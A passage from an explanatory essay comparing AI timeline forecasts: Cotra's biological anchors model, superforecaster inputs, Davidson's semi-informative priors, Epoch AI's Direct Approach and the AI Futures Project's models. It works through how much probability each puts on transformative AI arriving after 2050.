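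With Cotra's best guesses as inputs, the model puts about 54% of the probability after 2050, including 22% for after 2100 or never. With the tournament superforecasters' inputs, it puts about 80% after 2050. Algorithms have improved much faster since 2020 than either set of inputs allows for, and a rough correction for this lowers the figure to about 30%.

### How much computation would it take?

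Developers train a neural network by running it on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, as they go. The cost depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) the training takes. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained anything close, so she took the human brain as a guide and drew six different estimates, or "anchors", from biology. Four of them use the same formula:

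Training FLOP = F × H × D

Here F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. H is the "effective horizon", the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. D is the number of horizons of this length that training requires, which grows roughly as P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters.

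Cotra calculated F by taking an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and multiplying it by ten, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. A neural network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would typically have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and so need about 10¹³ stretches of experience.

H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model's prediction of the next word can be scored almost at once, but a model learning to master a new science might need a subjective year before anyone could tell whether it was succeeding. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. A fourth estimate, the genome anchor, assumes a horizon of several years but far fewer parameters.

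| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like running cost, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
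| Long horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | | 10% |

Each weight is the probability that the anchor describes the cheapest approach that would work. (The research group Epoch AI, in an otherwise helpful explanation of the model, gives 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones, the reverse of Cotra's weights.)

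The evolution anchor is the product of three rough numbers. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP per second. The result is 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is a billion billion times the compute used to train GPT-3 and a thousand times the median for the long-horizon anchor.

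Each anchor is a wide probability distribution, and the table gives only its median. Cotra reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP had been enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, so she set the probability of anything below that to zero and reduced the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

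The last row of the table covers the possibility that even repeating evolution wouldn't be enough to produce transformative AI. Cotra thought 10% was about right and couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more. Machines had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than animals needed to evolve those abilities.

### When could someone afford it?

The other half of the model is a forecast of the largest training run that anyone would be able and willing to pay for. It starts in 2025 and combines three trends:

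- **Hardware.** A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the amount doubles every 2.5 years, levelling off towards 10²⁴.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, and then grows with that economy at 3% a year.
- **Algorithms.** The computation needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a maximum improvement that depends on the anchor.

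The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, shows how the two halves fit together. Its horizon is about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, so the formula gives:

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10³³ FLOP

Cotra's median is ten times higher, probably because she multiplied whole distributions rather than only their central values. In 2025 the largest affordable training run is $1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a factor of 75 million below 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

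By 2050, a dollar buys 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much computation. Spending has reached its limit of 1% of American output. If output grows 3% a year from about $21 trillion in 2020, that limit is about $510 billion, or 510 times the 2025 spending figure. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, they add another factor of about 320. Together these factors multiply to about 170 million, more than twice the 75 million needed. On these settings the gap closes in about 2049, so roughly half of this anchor's probability falls after 2050.

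The full model repeats this comparison for every possible requirement and adds up the results using the weights. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports the output as about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. That leaves 54% after 2050, with 32% in the second half of the century and 22% later or never. Epoch AI gives 47% by 2050 and a median of 2052.

These are probabilities that someone could afford the training run, which isn't the same as having a transformative model. Cotra thought the reasons to expect transformative AI sooner or later than these probabilities imply roughly cancelled out, and she rounded the median to 2050. Her 2020 forecast therefore put about 50% after 2050.

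### What makes the model's late tail so large

Of the 54% probability that the model puts after 2050, up to 10 points come from the reserve for "none of these". The long-horizon and evolution anchors have a combined weight of 25%, most of which falls after 2050, as does about half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30%. These sources add up to at most about 50 points, so the rest must come from cases where the lower-compute anchors require more compute than their medians.

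The limits on the trends matter most for the anchors that require the most computation. In the worked example, the three trends together multiply effective computation by about 2.3 a year until spending reaches its limit in about 2042, and by about 1.7 a year after that. At the slower pace, the largest affordable run reaches the long-horizon median in about 2064. If spending kept doubling every two years, it would reach that median in about 2056.

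Under the evolution anchor, the limits nearly rule out transformative AI this century. The anchor requires 10⁴¹ FLOP, 250 trillion times the compute of the 2025 run. At their limits, cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 2.5 million and better algorithms a factor of 100,000, while spending can grow about 2,200-fold by 2100. Together these multiply to 560 trillion, which is just about enough, but only if everything reaches its limit in time.

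Part of the 22% after 2100 comes from how Cotra treats the reserve. In her text, she makes what she calls the "somewhat conservative assumption" that transformative AI won't arrive this century if no anchor is high enough. The calculation is slightly less conservative and shrinks the reserve to 3% by 2100, because a breakthrough could make an impossible task feasible. Starting with a reserve of 25% and scaling down the other weights to match would raise the probability after 2050 from 54% to about 62%.

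Cotra thinks the model understates the long-run chance of transformative AI because it covers only one route, training a single enormous model with methods like those of 2020. Over many decades, researchers would probably find other routes. They might train systems far more efficiently, or build AI that is superhuman at some important work but poor at the rest. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, adds that many specialised systems might together automate science without one extremely expensive training run.

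In the short run she expects the error to go the other way, because developers need more than computation. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the model, Cotra names data and suitable training environments as possible bottlenecks. For example, an AI can't practise running a company a trillion times unless someone builds a realistic enough environment for it to practise in. The model also leaves out wars, regulation and other outside events that could stop AI research.

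By this reasoning, the 22% probability after 2100 is too high. The 54% after 2050 is harder to correct because 2050 was 30 years away, within the period for which Karnofsky reports the model is probably most useful, from the next few years to about 50 years out.

### The superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted the price of computing power, the cost of the largest AI experiments and improvements in algorithms, but weren't asked about Cotra's anchors. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left everything else unchanged. The probability of being able to afford a transformative model fell to about 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100, which leaves about 80% after 2050. The model's median moved to about 2090.

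| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, mid-2020s | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive run, mid-2020s | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Time for spending on that run to double | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Hadshar found that spending growth made the biggest difference and hardware prices the second biggest. Repeating the medium-horizon example with both sets of inputs shows why. The figures below are exponents of ten, so they are added instead of multiplied.

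| Medium-horizon anchor, by 2050 | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable run in 2025 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Cheaper hardware | + 3.0 | + 1.8 |
| Higher spending | + 2.7 | + 0.9 |
| Better algorithms | + 2.5 | + 3.0 |
| **Equivalent FLOP with 2020 algorithms** | **34.8** | **31.1** |
| Requirement | 34.5 | 34.5 |

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress, but this hardly lowers the probability after 2050, because the model caps algorithmic improvement for the medium-horizon anchor at a factor of 1,000. They were also more pessimistic about spending, and the model doesn't cap the effect of that. If the cost of the largest training run starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, it is still below $300 million in 2050.

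Hadshar explains that many of the tournament's forecasters multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Cotra had instead started from what companies and governments would pay if they thought transformative AI was within reach. Some of the difference in hardware prices comes from the wording of the tournament question, which was about retail prices, while big companies pay a third to a half as much.

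By 2023, Epoch's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run to date had already passed the superforecasters' forecast for 2024. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a researcher who worked on the tournament expected both Cotra and the superforecasters to be wrong about the 2025 cost, but the superforecasters to be much more wrong. The researcher's best guess was $650 million. The researcher also leaned towards Cotra's view of how fast spending would grow.

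With the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs in Hadshar's analysis, the model puts 68% probability after 2050, and with their most conservative inputs it puts 93%. She treats this range as a 90% confidence interval for the result from the group's median. The experts' median inputs give similar results to the superforecasters', but the experts' most aggressive inputs put only 49% after 2050.

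The 80% is close to the 79.5% that superforecasters left after 2050 when asked about Bostrom and AGI, but the match gives the model limited support because the tournament participants never endorsed Cotra's anchors, and Hadshar doubts that they would have. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas they gave 3.75% in the follow-up survey, which defined transformative AI by economic growth.

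### Cotra's later forecasts

In August 2022, Cotra published a new personal forecast of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. That leaves 40% after 2050, ten points less than in 2020.

Her estimate changed mainly because she lowered the bar for what AI would need to do. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because if AI made that research ten times faster, AI that could automate the rest of science would soon follow.

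A model for this purpose could be smaller. It could also learn from short-horizon tasks, because programming gives quick feedback and the model doesn't need to master unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. Both changes shift weight towards the anchors that require less compute. Cotra had also seen AI improve faster than forecasters expected on several benchmarks. On the other hand, she was surprised that companies hadn't made more commercial use of language models, and new research suggested that a model of a given size needed more training data than she had assumed.

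The new forecast adds almost 4 percentage points of probability a year in the late 2030s but only 1 point a year in the 2040s. When readers questioned this drop, Cotra answered that the boom in spending couldn't last. If training runs costing tens of billions of dollars hadn't produced transformative AI by the 2040s or 2050s, there would be little room to increase budgets quickly, so each further year would add less to the chance of success. The same slowdown produces the long tail in the original model. Cotra said the exact numbers might shift if she thought about them more.

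Cotra has since moved to much earlier dates. In a later exchange with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by about 2031 or 2032 for a capability milestone easier to reach than transformative AI. She gave no figure for 2050 there, but presumably puts far less than half the probability after that year.

### A date or an upper limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, rejected the whole method. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he distrusted the anchors and expected a change of approach to make the calculations irrelevant. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900, and people could by 1920 because they had learned how, not because an existing method had become cheaper. He also argued that if existing methods would pay off only in the 2050s, researchers would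 probably find better ones before then. On either argument, transformative AI would come sooner than Cotra's median.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism attacks assumptions the model doesn't need. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says the report explicitly doesn't assume that transformative AI will come about in the way it describes. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses critics have found but still considers the method useful. He argues that training one giant model by trial and error is a crude and expensive way to get transformative AI. If even that method will probably become affordable this century, transformative AI should arrive no later than the date when it does.

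The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the probability after 2050. If the crude method has a 46% chance of being affordable by 2050, and better methods can only improve the odds, then the probability of transformative AI arriving after 2050 is at most 54%. Yudkowsky's argument also implies that the true figure is lower. The two sides disagree about whether this upper limit is informative, since it is compatible with a true probability of 5%.

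This limit fails, though, if developers can buy enough computation but not enough data, if no amount of training with present methods is enough, or if governments stop the work. Cotra's reserve covers only some of these possibilities. Karnofsky accepts that present methods may not be enough, but points out that the need for a breakthrough would delay AI past the middle of the century only if researchers failed to make one in several decades of well-funded work.

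The argument resumed in 2025 and 2026, when a median of 2050 began to look very late. Critics treated that median as a clear mistake and compared the 2020 model with Cotra's newer forecast. The model gave about 5% by 2028 and 9–11% by 2031 or 2032, and her newer figures for those years are about five times higher.

Others replied that the two forecasts concern different events. The newer one is about a level of capability, while the older one required an effect on the world as large as the Industrial Revolution's, which takes longer. This difference matters but is probably too small to explain the gap. One participant in the discussion thought the stricter event would add about two years to the median, and the medians are nearly twenty years apart. The 2020 figures are also for when someone could *afford* the training run, so the chance they implied of actually having the model by 2028 was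 even lower, which makes the revision larger.

Another objection was that it is too early to call anyone a fool for believing the 2050 forecast, because AGI may well arrive after 2037. That is also true, since an event that hasn't happened can't prove a median wrong. The model's inputs are easier to judge because there are now six years of data on them.

### The trends since 2020

Cotra got the growth of spending and the fall in hardware prices roughly right, according to Astral Codex Ten, which relies on a comparison by John Crox using data from Epoch. But the model underestimated progress in algorithms. It assumed that they would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while Crox found that they had been making it about three times as efficient. Because of this, longer training runs and smaller errors elsewhere, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the model's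 3.6-fold.

Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower algorithmic progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at such a vague goal. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where plenty of improvements are left to find, than on easy ones like AlexNet's, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

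Other estimates agree that she was too slow, though not on by how much.

| Source of estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms |
|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 1.2–1.4 times |
| Epoch, December 2022 | 2.5 times |
| Crox, using Epoch's data | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | About 6 times |

The last of these comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compares models across many tests. The newest evidence suggests that algorithms have mattered even more than raw computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere at the time. Cotra had assumed that the largest run in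 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶, so leading models have needed less raw computation than she allowed for.

Comparing such a model with the anchors requires converting its training compute into 2020 terms. Six years of sixfold annual gains make algorithms about 47,000 times as efficient, so 10²⁶ FLOP today is equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020. With threefold annual gains, it is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸. Both figures exceed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, and the higher one is half the short-horizon median. The medium-horizon median is 6,000 to 400,000 times larger than these figures. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that gap would close between about 2030 and 2032. Crox gets a similar answer, 2030, by putting Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model.

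This growth can't continue until 2050, but it would change the result even if it stopped much earlier. Algorithms would become a million times as efficient as in 2020 by about 2028 at the sixfold rate, or 2033 at the threefold rate. If they never improved again, and hardware and spending followed Cotra's own forecasts, the largest run in 2050 would use about 2 × 10³² FLOP. That is equivalent to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is just above the long-horizon median.

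The probability left after 2050 then consists of the 10% reserve, most of the evolution anchor's 10%, about half of the long-horizon anchor's 15% and a few points from the upper ends of the anchors that require less compute. The total is about 30%, compared with 54% in the original. It depends heavily on the weights given to the reserve and the evolution anchor, which have little to do with any trend. A reader who thinks that repeating evolution is an absurdly pessimistic standard, as Karnofsky more or less does, would put the total closer to 20%.

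There are two reasons to be cautious about the corrected figure. Gains on benchmarks may not carry over fully to the work that would transform an economy, as Cotra originally worried. The correction also repeats a flaw that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found in the original. Cotra used single numbers for the rate of algorithmic progress and the time hardware prices take to halve, which made the model's output look too certain. Treating both as uncertain would have put more probability on very early arrival and on arrival long after 2050.

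## How much do other models put after 2050?

The biological anchors model uses the human brain to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. Models with other starting points give very different answers. One based on little more than how long researchers have been trying to develop AI puts about 89% of the probability after 2050. Another, based on how language models improve with size, puts 15% there. Forecasts from a third model, which extrapolates from AI's progress at programming, put between about 6% and a little over 20% after 2050, and much of that comes from adjustments the forecasters made by hand.

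### Counting the years without AGI

In 2021, the year after Cotra's report, Open Philanthropy published *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), which estimates the probability of AGI by a particular date while deliberately leaving out almost everything people know about AI. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and works out what probability this person should give to AGI. Each year the person hears only how many researchers are working on AI, how much computation they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

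The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied the simplest answer. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, his rule puts the chance that it happens in the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. Each further failure lowers the chance a little, and the chance of failing every year until 2036 is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

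That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Continuing to 2050 gives 65/95, so Laplace's rule puts 68% after 2050.

Davidson thinks the rule is far too optimistic. Someone using it in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. The rule also gives a different answer if a trial lasts a month instead of a year, which makes no sense. He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/*N*, and a number *v* ("virtual successes") that controls how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting point. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is:

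1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which a forecaster starts with a 1/100 yearly chance and one virtual success. After 100 years of failure, the yearly chance halves to 1/200. If the forecaster starts with ten virtual successes instead, the chance falls only to 1/110, because the initial opinion was much firmer.

The starting chance matters most, and Davidson estimates it by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects. One comparison uses 11 advances that scientific fields set out to achieve, which took a median of 75 years. Others use technologies that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and calls all the arguments for it fairly weak. With one virtual success, the chance for 2021 is then 1/364, and the chance of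 no AGI by the end of 2050 is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 392/393 = 363/393 ≈ 92%

Counting each calendar year as one trial treats a year of research in 1956 as equal to a year today. Davidson also tries counting a trial each time the total amount of AI research grows by 1%, or each time the computation used in the largest training run grows by 1%. Both have been growing quickly, so the coming decades contain many more of these trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computation. His final forecast starts with 30% weight on each method and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusts the weights for the failures so far.

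| AGI has arrived | Low-end inputs | Central inputs | High-end inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| By 2050 | About 2% | About 11% | About 22% |
| By 2060 | About 3% | About 13% | About 24% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| **After 2050** | **About 98%** | **About 89%** | **About 78%** |

The 2036 and 2100 values are Davidson's, and the central value for 2050, 11%, comes from Epoch AI. The other values are straight-line interpolations. A straight line between Davidson's central values for 2036 and 2100 also gives 11% by 2050. In the central case, 80 of the 89 percentage points after 2050 are for arrival after 2100 or never.

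Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, published by Open Philanthropy, shows that when a forecast includes a chance that AGI is impossible, expecting faster progress at the start can lead to a lower probability of AGI later. Someone who started in 1956 with 20% on "impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule would be over 90% sure by 2020 that AGI is impossible, because the rule made early success likely and decades of failure count heavily against it. Someone who started with a 1/100 chance per year instead of Laplace's rule would be only 29% sure, and would give AGI by 2036 about four times the probability.

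More years have since passed without AGI, which raises the central estimate for after 2050 to about 92%. But very few people should adopt that figure as their forecast, because the model leaves out how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is approaching. Davidson presents the result as a starting point to update with that evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made the near-term probabilities too high because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, which is much harder to say now. Raising the probability of AGI by 2050 from 11% to 50% takes evidence that is about eight times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. The last five years of progress could easily be that strong, though the model can't measure this.

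### From predicting text to a limit on computation

Epoch AI's model uses just the sort of evidence that Davidson excludes. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), and their average error, called the loss, falls in a regular way as developers make them bigger and train them on more text. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula, or scaling law, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* adopts with slightly different constants:

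L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms measure how far the model's writing differs from human writing, and they shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

The smaller that difference is per token, the more text a judge has to read to tell whether an expert or an AI wrote it. If a judge could read an entire scientific paper and still not know, the AI could presumably do the reasoning that goes into such a paper, and Epoch AI expects cheap automated science to transform the economy. Its researchers guessed, with 80% confidence, that AI would reach that point when a judge needed between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens to tell. They also guessed that human judges need about 53 times as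 much text as an ideal judge who misses nothing.

A simplified calculation starts from the middle of the range, about 21,000 tokens, which an ideal judge could cut to about 400. Being 90% sure takes evidence equal to ln 9, or about 2.2, so the difference per token must be no more than 2.2/400 = 0.0055. By the formula above, reaching that difference takes at least about 10³⁴ FLOP.

That is a soft upper limit on what transformative AI requires, because an AI might do excellent science without writing exactly like a scientist. To turn the limit into a best guess, Epoch AI takes each value in the distribution and multiplies its distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in powers of ten, by 5/7. The largest training run in 2023 used about 10²⁵ FLOP. In the example, 10³⁴ becomes roughly 3 × 10³¹. The 5/7 is a judgement and doesn't follow from the scaling law. Matthew Barnett, who developed the method with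 Tamay Besiroglu, gave a personal estimate of about 10³² FLOP in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, with a standard deviation of three powers of ten.

The estimate is extremely sensitive to the length of the test. Requiring the AI to fool the judge for ten times as long multiplies the computation by about three million, before the 5/7 adjustment. The researchers' range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens therefore spreads the computation over 13 powers of ten on its own. Scaling laws can't narrow this range much because they precisely describe how the loss falls but provide very little information about how low it has to go.

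The rest of the model resembles biological anchors, simulated over thousands of possible futures. The largest affordable training run meets the requirement by 2030 in 57% of the simulations, by 2050 in 85% and by 2100 in 91%. That leaves a 15% probability that transformative AI arrives after 2050 or never, with 6 points between 2050 and 2100 and 9 points after 2100 or never.

So a simulation that hasn't succeeded by 2050 has only a 40% chance of succeeding in the next fifty years. As in biological anchors, the limits on growth explain this. The largest training run can cost at most a fixed share of world output, usually between 0.014% and 1.5%, and economic growth of about 2% a year raises that limit less than threefold between 2050 and 2100. Algorithms can also improve only so far, typically to about 160,000 times their 2023 efficiency. If the requirement is still a million times too high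 in 2050, there is almost no growth left to close the gap.

Epoch AI warns that models of this type can overstate the chance of a very long wait, because they don't include how investment and research respond to AI's progress. But they also leave out obstacles that could make the wait longer. The calculation above requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens of training data, far more text than the web contains, and doesn't account for where that data would come from or for regulation. It also gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and 50% by 2029. Excluding the years that have already passed raises the probability of arrival after 2050 from 15% to about 20%.

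In 2023, Hadshar ran an earlier version of the model with forecasts from the 2022 tournament in place of some of Epoch AI's inputs.

| Inputs | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 38% | 66% | 62% |
| Tournament experts | 49% | 74% | 51% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 version | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| Epoch AI, latest version | 85% | 91% | 15% |

Spending made the largest difference. The superforecasters expected the cost of the largest run to grow by 6–11% a year, and Epoch AI expected 34–91%. Slower algorithmic progress made almost as much difference. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its estimates of both growth rates, and the latest version of its model puts half as much probability after 2050 as the version Hadshar used.

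With the superforecasters' inputs, the biological anchors model puts about 80% on transformative AI arriving after 2050. The same inputs give a figure 18 points lower in the Direct Approach, which uses a different requirement. The Direct Approach also gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with 35% from biological anchors, and both are above the superforecasters' own survey answer. Their inputs are not fully comparable with Epoch AI's, because the tournament's question about algorithms concerned image recognition and Hadshar had to use the forecasters' 90% ranges where Epoch AI's model expects 80% ranges.

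### From programming to everything else

The AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group's model focuses on AI research because the group expects AI that can do this work to soon produce AI that can do the rest. The first milestone is an "automated coder", reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A later milestone, which the group treats as AGI, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the last is superintelligence.

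The version published as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) based its date for the automated coder on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures that length by how long the same programming tasks take a skilled person. The length has been doubling every few months, and the model extrapolated this trend to the length an automated coder would need.

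Nobody knows what that length is. Kokotajlo wondered whether month-long tasks would be enough or whether they would need to be 100 years long. It is also unclear whether the pace of doubling will stay steady or speed up. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, steady doubling delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this one setting could move the date much more, from 2028 to 2049. In METR's alternative model, which has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33, AI automates over 99% of AI research and development in late 2032.

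In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project responded to these weaknesses by adding two other trends. The group's favourite is how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If they work twice as fast with AI, the speed-up is 2, and the useful part, the speed-up minus one, is 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this useful part doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo puts the present speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20:

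log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

That puts the automated coder in spring 2028. The evidence for these inputs is thin. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, but employees probably overestimate it. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its method underestimated it.

But the uncertainty about the present speed-up hardly affects the probability after 2050. Starting from a speed-up of 1.04 instead of 2 delays the automated coder only until early 2030. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the doubling time would have to be nearly six years for the automated coder to arrive after 2050. Anyone who expects it that late must therefore think that the trend will break, not just that the group has measured it badly.

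The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and the best models have been gaining about 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year, and extrapolates to the revenue it thinks a company would have when it first builds an automated coder.

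All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds reassuring. This should reassure outsiders less, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits it may have leaned towards its existing views without realising. Sarma and colleagues call for independent researchers to stress-test influential models like this one.

Once an automated coder exists, programming no longer limits research. Progress depends on how much computation is available for experiments and on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better AI has better taste, which helps it build still better AI. If that effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. Otherwise, progress continues at a pace set largely by the supply of chips. In the 2026 version, companies must also train a new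 model before they can benefit from improved software, which slows this stage.

In December 2025, the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would come within three years of the automated coder, using inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters. Lifland used his own judgement to raise this to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip design and manufacturing. If either figure is roughly right, an automated coder in the early 2030s would leave plenty of time for the later milestones before 2050. Most of the probability after 2050 must then come from cases where the automated coder itself arrives very late.

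| Forecast | Milestone | Published points | After 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, December 2025, adjusted | AGI | 94% by 2050 | 6% |
| Lifland, December 2025, model | Automated coder | 50% by late 2030, 90% by 2062 | About 15% |
| Lifland, December 2025, adjusted | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2032, 90% by 2085 | About 22% |
| Third forecaster, mid-2026, model | Automated coder | 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 | 2–3% |
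| Third forecaster, mid-2026, adjusted | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | 6–9% |

Kokotajlo stated the 6% directly. It is lower than the "at least 10%" that Forethought reports for the same milestone, perhaps because the two figures come from different dates. Lifland's figures come from lognormal curves fitted through the two published points. The last two rows are less certain because they extend a curve well beyond 2035, but the third forecaster's model puts at most about 10% after 2050, and at most 20% after adjustment.

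The December figures may be out of date. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in the mid-2026 update.

The model itself produces a late tail. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that it expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow over time. If the automated coder hasn't arrived by the early 2030s in a simulation, progress is therefore slower from then on, and a small increase in the requirements for the automated coder can delay it by decades.

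Both Lifland and the third forecaster then lengthened the tail by hand. Lifland was worried about mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. The first worry has a good precedent, since the model's forerunner had predicted that a similar milestone would arrive about five years sooner, partly because of a bug and partly because it didn't properly account for diminishing returns to research. The third forecaster suggested that AI might become technically brilliant but remain too unreliable or untrustworthy to work without human programmers. Kokotajlo took two missing abilities seriously, learning on the job and learning from few examples, but doubted that AI needs either to speed up research dramatically.

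None of the 2026 forecasts allows for a deliberate slowdown. The group now says that it is forecasting what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This matters a lot when the starting figure is so small. Suppose that 6% is right under that condition, and that there is a 10% chance of a slowdown lasting past 2050. The probability after 2050 becomes:

0.90 × 6% + 0.10 × 100% ≈ 15%

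More than half of the total now comes from something that the model leaves out.

| Possible cause of delay | Davidson | Direct Approach | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows more slowly | Modelled, as fewer trials each year | Modelled, with a limit on spending | Modelled |
| Present methods lack a necessary ability | Only through the low chance per trial | Only through the wide range of requirements | Added by judgement |
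| Training data runs short | Left out | Left out | Added by judgement |
| Chips and other physical things take time to build | Left out | Only as a trend in hardware | Largely left out; judgement shortens the wait |
| Governments or companies slow AI down | Left out | Left out | Excluded by assumption |
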